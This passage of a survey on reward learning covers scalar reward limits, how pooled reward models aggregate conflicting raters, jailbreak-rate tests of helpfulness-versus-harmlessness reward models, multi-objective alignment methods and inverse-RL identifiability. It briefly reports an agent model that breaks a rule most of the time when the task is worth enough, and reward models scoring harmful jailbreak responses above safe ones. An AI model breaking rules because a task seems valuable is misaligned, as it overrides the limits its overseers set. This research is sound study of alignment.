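For any one environment, some ordinary reward can express the same goal. In a familiar city, the company could list every combination of position and battery charge from which the taxi can't reach a charger, and penalize those. But the list would be wrong in a city with different chargers. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward works in every environment, unless the modal task doesn't actually depend on the environment.

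Bowling and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover such goals because it assumes that preferences over histories don't depend on the environment. The same ride could be acceptable in a city with a charger nearby and unacceptable in one without. Adding memory doesn't solve this, because memory records what has happened rather than what could have happened. A taxi with a good map could calculate whether it can still reach a charger and include the answer in its state, but then part of the goal is in the map rather than the reward.

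Such goals may be worth the effort. Skalse and Abate suggest that an agent trained in a simulator should avoid both dangerous states and states from which it could easily reach one, because the simulator may underestimate the risk. Similar reasoning applies to preventing side effects that people can't undo.

Abel and colleagues describe another task that no reward can express. The designer accepts one policy and rejects another, though the two differ only in a state that neither ever reaches. The policies produce identical histories, so their returns are the same, and again memory can't help. The designer's preference violates the assumption of Bowling and colleagues that preferences between policies depend on the histories they produce. It's hard to see why a designer would care about a state that really is unreachable, and if the designer cares because it might become reachable, the goal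 is about more than the present environment.

### Reward as a language

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the reward hypothesis among assumptions that have shaped the field. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) suggests treating goals as representations, much as linguists treat sentences. On this view, a reward function is the form of a goal, and its meaning is the ranking of policies it produces. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and doubling every reward leaves the meaning unchanged because the ranking stays the same.

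In these terms, the shaping bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell identified change the form of a goal but preserve the optimal behaviour.

Combining goals is also different from combining behaviours. In an example from Abel and Ho, a rat can reach a large piece of cheese by either of two paths, one on each side, and each path passes a small piece. Averaging the two paths takes the rat straight up the middle, where it misses both small pieces. It has to combine the goals first and then plan a new path.

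Ways of writing goals also differ in their practical advantages. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Temporal logic can express instructions such as "visit the airport before the university", and reward machines add a small memory that tracks progress through a task. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 such methods in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* and found none that was both easy to optimize and able to express nearly everything.

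Scalar Markov rewards are popular partly because they are convenient, which is a reasonable basis for choosing them but not evidence that people's goals have the same form. Abel and Ho's framework mainly makes this choice explicit, and they don't propose a single replacement.

### What a learned reward inherits

Learning a reward doesn't remove any of these limits. Suppose the company records thousands of drivers who use each road once per round trip, half going out by the motorway and half by the back road. At each end, drivers choose each road half the time. If the state includes only the taxi's location, maximum entropy IRL gives the two roads the same reward, and a taxi that follows the fitted model chooses between them at random. On half its round trips it uses the same road both ways, which none of the drivers did, and it would still do so if the company recorded a million more drivers.

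Adding the last road to the state would fix this, but somebody has to know that the last road matters. An algorithm could instead store the whole history, but 20 journeys with a choice of two roads each allow more than a million histories. Abel and colleagues cite this growth in the number of histories as one reason for studying Markov rewards. A neural network can learn to store just the useful information, as MuZero does in its hidden state, but only if the reward it trains on depends on the past.

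Subramani and colleagues observe that many reward models, including the one used to train a simulated robot to do backflips, score each step separately and add up the scores. Such a model can't learn that a second mistake is worse than the first unless the state shows that the first one happened.

Reward models for chatbots avoid part of this problem because they score a whole answer at once, so they can penalize a second digression more than the first. But training still maximizes an average score, so it has the same difficulty with limits on averages. A developer who wants the chatbot to refuse at most 1 percent of harmless requests can't rely on better ratings to teach the reward model that limit and would have to add it to the training objective separately.

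Making an agent uncertain about the reward doesn't help either if every candidate is a scalar Markov reward. An agent that averages over the candidates still maximizes a scalar Markov reward, and no evidence can lead it to a goal that none of them expresses. Skalse and Abate therefore call for methods that learn other kinds of objectives. They also leave open how much an agent can lose by pursuing the closest scalar reward instead. An answer would help designers judge when the simpler method is good enough.

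## What a learned score does with conflicting goals and people

A company that trains a reward model usually pools judgements from many people, some of whom care about speed and others about comfort, and fits a single score to all of them. The judgements conflict, so the score can't agree with everyone. The training loss determines whose judgement counts for more, usually without anyone having decided whose should.

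### A voting rule inside the loss

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the rule is. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity, the criterion the rater applied or a lapse of attention. They prove that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda count, a rule that voting theorists have studied since the eighteenth century. The Borda count of an option is its average win rate against the others:

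$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

Here $n$ is the number of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of judgements that favour $a$ over $b$. The reason is that training stops when the win rates the model predicts for each option add up to the observed ones:

$$\sum_{b\neq a}\sigma\big(\hat u(a)-\hat u(b)\big)=\sum_{b\neq a}p(a,b)$$

An option with a higher score $\hat u(a)$ has a higher predicted total, so the scores must rank the options in the same order as their average win rates. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can assign any score to any option.

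Suppose the taxi company asks passengers to compare three driving styles: brisk (A), moderate (B) and very gentle (C). Sixty percent rank A over B over C, and 40 percent rank B over C over A. The win rates are:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brisk (A)** | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Moderate (B)** | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| **Gentle (C)** | 0.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.2 |

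The learned score puts the moderate style first, although most passengers prefer the brisk one. With B's score set to zero, the fitted scores are about −0.31 for A and −1.55 for C, so the model predicts that 42 percent of passengers prefer A to B. The true figure is 60 percent, and asking more passengers wouldn't correct the error.

The brisk style (A) is what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one head to head. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to pick such a winner among the faults that reward models inherit from Borda, along with sensitivity to near-copies of an option. Without the gentle style (C), the brisk one would win by 60 to 40. If the company draws the two styles in each comparison independently, and A and B come up equally often, B takes the lead once C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. The company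 could therefore change the winner just by showing more gentle rides, even though they are nobody's favourite.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF does respect majorities if a single rater labels each pair. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, so an option that wins all its comparisons ranks first. But in the taxi example, there is a 40 percent chance that the one rater favours B over A.

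Borda also gives raters a reason to lie. If the brisk passengers claim to like the moderate style least, its average drops to 0.4, the gentle style's average rises to 0.5, and the brisk style wins with 0.6.

Still, choosing the moderate style isn't obviously a mistake. Everyone ranks it first or second, while 40 percent rank the brisk style last. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes Borda as favouring the compromise that no group strongly objects to, and many people would probably make the same choice here.

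The bigger problem is that win rates leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' ratings. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose they make up 80 percent of customers, and the information is worth −1 point to each of them and 20 points to each of the others. It is then worth 3.2 points on average, but answers that include it lose 80 percent of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

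Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can reliably recover the average utility from comparisons like these, because the data don't contain it. The learned ranking does match the average if the hidden context acts as random noise with the same distribution for every option. Pooling is therefore fairly safe when raters are merely careless, but much less safe when groups of them want different things. Averaging could also let a small group with extreme preferences outweigh everyone else.

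The problem is worse in real reward models because they can't assign an arbitrary score to every option. Rawat describes a result by Ge and colleagues (2024) on Bradley–Terry models whose reward is a weighted sum of features. Such a model can rank one answer above another that every rater prefers, which the Borda count never does.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic. Raters judged half of its comparisons by which answer was more helpful and honest, and the other half by which was more harmless. When the halves are pooled, the criterion becomes hidden context, meaning that it affects the raters' choices but is not part of the reward model's input.

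The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then had the models score pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which a reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
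|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categories, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categories, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful response higher a quarter of the time. A harmful response to a jailbreak prompt is usually the more helpful of the two, so a high score for helpfulness made up for a low score for safety. The experiment tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them.

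### Predicting a spread of scores

The lower rows of the table show the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, which is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a bell curve, so the probability that raters prefer $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores.

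This method detected the hidden context without any labels for it. In the bell-curve model, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the two combined.

Although both versions could detect a conflict, they preferred harmful responses more often than the ordinary model did when responses were ranked by their mean scores. The improvement came from ranking them by the 1st percentile of their scores, a pessimistic estimate. A response with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 then scores about −2 and ranks below one with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which scores 1.8. With this ranking, accuracy on helpfulness was about two points lower than the ordinary model's.

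The percentile is again a single number per answer, and developers choose which percentile to use. The spread shows that raters disagree but not who they are or why they disagree, so this method could penalize an honest answer to a contested political question in the same way as instructions for a crime.

A bell curve also can't distinguish an answer that half the raters love and half hate from one whose ratings spread widely around the middle. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model whose distributions can have several peaks, and multiple peaks appeared more often on answers that divided human raters. But comparisons alone may not determine the spread. If 84 percent of raters prefer one answer, the gap between the means could be 1 with a combined standard deviation of 1, or 3 with a combined standard deviation of 3. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026)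 therefore adds coarse labels of each answer's quality. Such labels seem necessary if developers want to rely on a low percentile, which depends on the spread.

### One reward for each group

If the hidden context is which group a rater belongs to, an algorithm can try to recover the groups. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that person's choices. They retrain each model on its own raters' data and repeat until the groups settle. The language model then trains on

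$$\max_\pi\min_u\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r_u(x,y)\big]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and improves the policy for that group.

To show why this might be needed, the researchers trained a single reward model on two groups of raters with different tastes, both simulated by GPT-4. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted their choices with 67 and 70 percent accuracy. When one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, accuracy rose to 72 percent for the majority and fell to 42 percent for the minority, worse than guessing.

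The clustering found the right groups within four rounds. In one of three tests, the max-min model beat the original language model in 57.5 percent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 60 percent by the minority's. With a single reward trained on the ten-to-one mixture, the figures were 55 and 45 percent. The test had only 50 prompts, so the small difference for the majority means little, but the minority also did better under max-min in the other two tests. There were exactly two groups and the algorithm was given that number, whereas real people don't fall into such clear groups. The method also needs several judgements from each identifiable rater, which anonymous data don't provide.

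Max-min keeps the groups' scores separate until policy training, and it can produce a different policy from any fixed weighted sum. But the scores need a common scale, which comparisons don't provide, and adding a constant to all of one group's scores can change which group counts as worst off. A small group whose demands are hard to satisfy could also take up most of the training. *MPO* (2025) adds that training on several competing rewards can be unstable and that using several reward models takes a lot of compute.

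### A set of policies instead of a compromise

Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LEMUR*, postpone the trade-off. Their method learns one reward model per teacher and trains six policies, each with its own weights on the teachers' rewards:

$$J_i=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathbf{w}_i^{\top}\hat{\mathbf r}(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

An algorithm adjusts the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ during training to spread the policies over different trade-offs. Afterwards, each person picks the policy they like best.

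The experiments used four simulated tasks with two scripted teachers. For example, one teacher's feedback favored a running robot going fast, and the other's favored it going slowly and saving energy. Agents made almost no progress with either a single reward model trained on all the feedback or the average of two separate reward models. LEMUR came closest to matching an agent trained on the teachers' real rewards.

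Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers measured success. They gave each teacher the best of the available policies, and LEMUR had six while the pooled and averaged agents had one. PbMORL is a fairer comparison because it also trains six policies, though it learns one reward model from everyone's feedback. Sets of policies are usually compared by hypervolume, the size of the region of score combinations they cover. On a hopping robot, LEMUR's hypervolume was 3.67 million and PbMORL's was 2.27 million. On the other three tasks, the difference was within one standard deviation, and PbMORL was slightly ahead on two.

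LEMUR normally used 3,900 questions per teacher, although 260 were enough to learn adequate policies for the running robot. In the main experiments, the reward models also received the exact weights behind each answer, which real people couldn't supply. LEMUR still found good compromises without them. Two of the researchers then acted as teachers, making 200 comparisons each in under half an hour, and one of the resulting policies balanced their two wishes. This shows that LEMUR can work with people, but not yet that it works with people who don't know the method.

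Every LEMUR policy still trains on a scalar, in this case a weighted sum, so LEMUR misses compromises that no weighted sum selects, like the middle policy in the last section's table. It does preserve the choice between policies, which is valuable for a taxi that can drive differently for each passenger, but less helpful when one decision affects everybody, such as how fast the taxi passes a school.

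### When the total rises and one objective falls

Keeping the rewards separate doesn't ensure that training will improve all of them. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to solve mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. After training on accuracy alone, 53.5 percent of the model's answers were correct, compared with 35.9 percent after training on a weighted sum of all three rewards.

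The researchers call this cross-objective interference and count it when one objective falls well below its peak while another improves. They tested nine existing ways of combining rewards and one of their own on three small models. Nineteen of the 30 runs showed interference, and accuracy was the objective that fell in every case. Eighteen of those 19 runs used one of the two Qwen2.5 models, so the choice of model mattered more than the way the rewards were combined. In a programming task, the pass rate fell from 56.5 to 42.4 percent as programs shrank from 73 to 19 tokens.

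Lu and Jiang explain part of this with a simple law. If $s$ is the combined score and $\eta$ is the size of a small training step, the expected value of objective $m$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_m,s)$$

Training on the total improves an objective if the answers that do well on it also tend to have a high total. For example, a model might give two answers equally often. One is long and correct, and scores 1 for accuracy and 0.2 each for clarity and conciseness, a total of 1.4. The other is short and wrong, and scores 0 for accuracy and 1 each for clarity and conciseness, a total of 2. The covariance between accuracy and the total is −0.15, so a training step of size 0.1 lowers expected accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Further steps keep lowering accuracy while raising the total.

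The law describes one step and doesn't predict where training will end. In the mathematics experiment, the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, yet accuracy fell from its peak. Lu and Jiang suggest that, depending on the model, training can also stall near solutions that favour the easier objectives.

The proposed remedy, COVER, raises an objective's weight when its covariance drops below a target. With the highest target, final accuracy rose from 35.8 to 43.5 percent, while conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. By then accuracy had 74 percent of the total weight. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from weighting accuracy more heavily, a different trade-off from the one the developers started with. COVER also did not stop a summarization model's summaries from shrinking to about four tokens.

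Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, keep the weights fixed and change the direction of each step. Their method, RACO, uses one DPO loss for each objective instead of a reward model. When the losses conflict, it shifts the update towards one that improves them all, within limits set by the user's weights. In 60 percent of the pairs in their summary data, the better summary was the longer one, so quality and conciseness conflicted. With 80 percent of the weight on quality, RACO was the only one of three methods that also made Llama 3 more concise. Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges to a point where no small change can improve the weighted sum of the losses, so it still ends up trading one objective for another.

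### Majorities that contradict each other

In all these methods, each reward gives every answer a score, which implies that preferences are transitive, but a group's preferences may not be. If a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. Every option has an average win rate of one half, so a Bradley–Terry model gives them all the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

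A preference model can avoid this by taking in two answers at once and predicting $P(y\succ y')$ directly, with no separate score for either. Nash learning then looks for the policy that does best against its toughest opponent:

$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi')$$

In the example, the solution is to give each answer a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. This moves further from a fixed score than the other remedies do, although training still maximizes a single win probability.

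The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff cites a proof that the chance of such a cycle approaches one as the pool of raters grows. But people's preferences often have more structure than the proof assumes. If every passenger has a favourite point on the scale from brisk to gentle and likes styles less the further they are from it, majorities can't form a cycle.

Nash learning also leaves minorities worse off than Borda does. With the original taxi passengers, the brisk style beats both others, so the Nash policy always drives briskly and 40 percent of passengers get their last choice. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes policies that represent groups in proportion to their size. For the taxi, that could mean driving briskly on 60 percent of rides and moderately on the rest.

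In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) take a more general approach and design loss functions that correspond to other voting rules. One is Copeland's rule, which picks the option that beats the most rivals, in this case the brisk style. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining rankings satisfies every condition people might reasonably want, so even with a better loss function, someone has to choose which conditions to satisfy.

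### Who makes the trade-off, and when

Defenders of a single score can reply that an agent has to do something in the end. A taxi can't drive both briskly and gently at the same moment, and a chatbot either mentions the Pell Grant or doesn't. This is correct, and it means that keeping several numbers can't avoid trade-offs. The methods do differ in when the trade-off happens and who controls it:

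| Method | When the numbers become one | What decides the trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | When the model fits the ratings | The mix of raters and of answers compared |
| Distribution of scores | When answers are ranked | The percentile that developers choose |
| Max-min over groups | At each training step | The group with the lowest score |
| LEMUR | In each policy's training | Whoever picks a policy afterwards |
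| RACO | At each training step | The weights that users set |
| Nash learning | During training | Majorities between pairs of answers |

The pooled model is the hardest to defend on these grounds. Its trade-off depends on who happened to rate and what they compared, and the score doesn't record it. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that a scalar can't show whether a system stayed safe by being useless or became useful by breaking a rule. They also tested four models on 91 invented prompts involving conflicting goals, disagreement between people or missing information. Only 13.7 percent of the responses recognized the difficulty and handled it appropriately. The set is a demonstration rather than a benchmark, but it shows how a model can sound careful without asking, for instance, whether the user has permission.

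Separate outputs also don't guarantee that a method will preserve several acceptable answers. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse raters can reduce those answers to one target.

Fixed weights have another weakness when the stakes vary. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) studies an agent that must sometimes choose between completing a task and following a rule. If the rule counts for 5 points and the agent chooses by a logistic function of the difference in points, it breaks the rule 5 percent of the time when the task is worth 2 points and 99 percent when it is worth 10, even in situations where people never approve of breaking it.

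Brennan and colleagues propose an agent that learns the trade-off from how often people reward each choice in each kind of situation. If people favour the task in 20 of 100 cases, an agent that began undecided chooses it about 21 percent of the time. Later training can undo this. If only the task is rewarded from then on, the agent chooses it half the time after 60 more cases, or after 600 if it had ten times as much initial experience. Where a single violation would be disastrous, the researchers prefer a prohibition, though a mistaken prohibition can't correct itself. Their theory concerns an idealized learner and their experiments used small networks, so it isn't yet known whether language models behave this way.

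### Preferences and the reasons behind them

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a different objection to all of these methods in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that the preferences these methods start from are a poor stand-in for values. A preference ranks one option above another but leaves out the reason, which a system needs in order to judge a case that nobody has rated. For example, a passenger may prefer a fast ride because they have a flight to catch, but want a gentle one the next day.

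People also can't always rank their options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and a secure life in a country without political freedom. Such a person may prefer neither without finding them equally good. If raters have to answer anyway, the form will record a preference that didn't exist before. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also points out that RLHF assumes each rater already has a preference and that the task measures it. If either assumption is false, the votes are unreliable, and a fairer rule for combining them won't correct that.

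Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages: a person evaluates the options by separate concepts, such as helpfulness and honesty, weighs these against each other for the case at hand where possible, and then decides. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make such trade-offs. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) likewise calls for "thick" models of value that represent more than a ranking. It also criticizes writing values down as plain text, because text leaves open what values are and how they fit together.

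For systems that serve many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace combined preferences with standards that the people affected negotiate for the system's role. This works well for the admissions chatbot, because most people would probably agree that a good adviser tells eligible students about financial aid, even if most customers find the information boring. Agreement would be harder to reach on a politically divisive question, and if a standard requires an adviser to be both brief and thorough, someone must still decide how much to include.

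## Whether the evidence determines the reward

Suppose the taxi company avoids conflicts between people by learning from a single driver, who has one consistent goal that a scalar Markov reward can express. The company could still infer the wrong reward, however long it watched, because different rewards can lead to identical behaviour. This is the problem of identifiability. The company may also be wrong about how the driver's choices depend on the reward.

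### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

A reward of zero fits any driver who never makes a mistake. Excluding it doesn't solve the problem, because other rewards also give all policies the same return. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call any reward with this property trivial and point out that some trivial rewards aren't constant. For example, a reward could give 90 points for entering a charging station and subtract 100 for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two cancel.

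A Boltzmann-rational driver with any preferences rules out trivial rewards, which predict that the driver chooses every action equally often. But someone could add the same disguise to the driver's real reward without changing the behaviour. This is potential shaping, the kind of bonus from the first section that preserves the optimal policy. If each state has a potential $\Phi(s)$, the return of a trajectory becomes

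$$G'=\sum_t\gamma^t\big[r_t+\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=G-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. (If the task ends, the final state needs a potential of zero.) All trajectories from the same starting state lose the same amount, so the ranking of policies can't change. The value of each action in state $s$ also falls by $\Phi(s)$, so a Boltzmann-rational driver chooses each action exactly as often as before.

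Suppose a taxi can drive from its depot straight to the airport for a reward of 4, or stop to charge on the way, which gives −1 for the detour and then 6 for finishing the trip with a full battery. With $\gamma=0.9$, charging is worth $-1+0.9\times6=4.4$, and a Boltzmann-rational driver charges 60 percent of the time. Adding a potential of 100 at the charging station raises the detour's reward to 89 and lowers the reward for finishing to −94, but charging is still worth $89-0.9\times94=4.4$. The driver behaves the same way under both rewards, so observing that behavior can't show which one is real.

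A second ambiguity arises when the reward depends on an uncertain outcome. The driver's choice depends only on an action's average reward, so a reward function can give more to one outcome and less to another without affecting behaviour if the average stays the same. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls this redistribution and proves that Boltzmann-rational or maximum-entropy behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and redistribution. Perfectly optimal behaviour determines less, since it shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are.

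Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, write out every reward that fits a maximum-entropy expert, for rewards that depend on the state and action:

$$R_f(s,a)=f(s)+\lambda\log\pi^*(a\mid s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s')\mid s,a]$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, $\lambda$ is the weight the expert gives to randomness, and $f$ can be any function of the state with a finite average square. If $f$ is zero, the reward for an action is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the probability that the expert takes it. For the taxi, with $\lambda=1$, the rewards are −0.51 for going to charge, −0.91 for driving directly and 0 for leaving the charging station. This reward explains the driver's behavior perfectly but contains nothing about batteries or airports. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen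 and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that IRL restricted to rewards of this form is equivalent to copying the expert directly.

### When the ambiguity matters

This ambiguity is harmless if the taxi works in the environment where the driver gave the demonstrations, with the same discount factor, because all the rewards that fit a Boltzmann-rational driver rank policies in the same order there. If the environment or the discount factor changes, those rewards can rank policies differently.

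If the discount factor rises from 0.9 to 0.91, charging is worth 4.46 under the original reward and remains the better choice. Under the shaped reward, it is worth only $89-0.91\times94=3.46$, so the taxi drives directly to the airport. The reward based on logarithms leads to the opposite error. At a discount factor of 0.8, the taxi still charges under that reward, although charging is worth only 3.8 under the original reward and is no longer the better choice.

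Redistribution changes the rewards for individual outcomes but keeps their average the same, so its effect on behaviour can appear when the transition probabilities change. In an example from Skalse and Abate, an agent on a slippery grid that tries to move right lands directly to the right, diagonally up or diagonally down, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each outcome. Another gives −1 for landing directly to the right, 3 for the upper diagonal and 1 for the lower one, which also averages 1. Under both rewards, the values for moving left are the same with the signs reversed. Behaviour on the slippery grid therefore can't show which of the two rewards the agent has. On a dry grid, where the agent always lands where it aims, it goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

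Skalse and Abate measure such differences by removing shaping and redistribution from two rewards, rescaling them to the same size and taking half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the rewards rank all policies identically and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, the set of rewards that fit the old behaviour has a diameter of 1, the largest possible. The same holds for any change in the discount factor if actions affect what happens next.

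These are worst cases, and some of them need implausible rewards. In the taxi example, shaping reverses the choice at 0.91 only if the charging station's potential exceeds 46, which makes the reward for finishing the trip less than −40. A company could rule that out if it knew that no single step was worth more than 20 points either way. But such a limit helps only when the change is small relative to the driver's preference, and the company would have to learn the limit from something other than the driver's behaviour.

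### Narrowing the set

More varied evidence helps narrow down the reward. The slippery and dry grids together distinguish the two rewards, and Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Cao and colleagues (2021) that combining environments reduces the ambiguity of a maximum-entropy expert's reward. Changing the environment cannot remove the ambiguity due to shaping in its general form, but this ambiguity is harmless as long as the discount factor stays the same, because shaping preserves the optimal policies whatever the transition probabilities are.

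Observing the taxi driver at a second discount factor would remove much of the ambiguity due to shaping. At 0.5, the driver would charge 12 percent of the time under the original reward and almost always under the shaped one. The company could also calculate the reward for finishing the trip by dividing the drop in the log-odds of charging, from 0.4 to −2, by the 0.4 drop in the discount factor, which gives $2.4/0.4=6$. But a company can't set a driver's discount factor, and two drivers who discount differently may also want different things.

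The alternative is to restrict the reward in advance. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every state, called the anchor, an approach that Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar (2002). This is reliable only if there is a good reason for the value chosen. If the company knows that finishing the trip from the charging station is worth 6, the ambiguity in the example disappears. If it sets that reward to zero for convenience, it gets the reward that went wrong at a discount factor of 0.8.

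Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the next step, where demonstrations come from one environment, such as a test track, and the learned policy has to work in another, such as city streets. The obvious method estimates the reward first and then plans with it, so errors in the first stage carry over into the second. They instead solve the equations for both environments together, which cancels the part of the final error that is proportional to the first-stage error. Experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment confirmed the advantage. However, their method needs an anchor before it starts and provides no way to check whether the anchor is true.

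The other recent results concern how quickly the estimate improves with more data. Belomestny and colleagues use a least-squares rule to select one reward from the set that fits, and bound the error in estimating it from finite data. They note that this rule picks a representative reward but doesn't remove the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour study rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They show that the expected mismatch between the expert's trajectories and the learner's exceeds the mismatch under the best weights by an amount that shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ demonstrations. Under earlier bounds, which shrank in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, halving the guaranteed error took four times as many demonstrations. It now takes twice as many.

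Their squared error in the weights shrinks at the same rate, but their measure of it ignores differences the behaviour can't reveal. By this measure, the two drivers in the toll-road example have the same weights, even though one of them didn't mind tolls at all. The guarantee also holds when the behavioural model is wrong, but the estimate then converges to the best-fitting weights rather than the driver's real ones.

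### Values or mistakes

So far we have assumed that the algorithm is given the way the driver's choices depend on the reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a pair $(p,R)$, where $R$ is a reward function and $p$ is a planner, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the policy $\pi$ has to find a pair for which $p(R)=\pi$.

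Suppose a driver brakes for cyclists but sometimes misses an exit. The sensible explanation is that the driver wants to arrive without hurting anyone and is occasionally distracted. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction supplies others:

- The driver wants nothing, and the planner produces this behaviour whatever the reward is.
- The driver wants to make exactly the movements that the driver makes, including the missed exits, and looks only one step ahead.
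- The driver wants the opposite of what the sensible explanation claims, and the planner is wrong in exactly the opposite way.

All of these predict the same actions in every situation, so watching the driver in more cities can't show which is right. If an observer makes no assumptions about the planner, any reward function can fit the driver's actions. Whatever policy a machine then adopts, under at least one of those reward functions it would do at least half as badly as the worst possible case.

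Scientists usually deal with this sort of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the planner and the reward. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. The odd explanations add only a line or two to a description of the policy, so they are about as simple as possible. The sensible explanation also has to record which actions were mistakes and how serious they were, which probably takes a lot more information.

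That last step is a conjecture. To support it, the paper cites an experiment in which the final digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of the participants would have to specify how strong the effect was and why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The argument also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could describe the sensible pair in a single character.

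However, the conclusion doesn't depend entirely on the conjecture. Even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, the one in which the driver wants the opposite would be almost as simple, because reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward takes very little code.

Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if he has four tens, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want to win money and think, from the cards, that Bob probably doesn't have four tens, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think, from his confidence, that he probably does. In this situation, the two rewards are exact opposites. Reading the algorithm in Alice's head might show which reward she has, but only to someone who already knew which parts of it represented cards, confidence and winning.

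### How far modest assumptions go

People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, together with enough data, would be sufficient to infer a person's reward.

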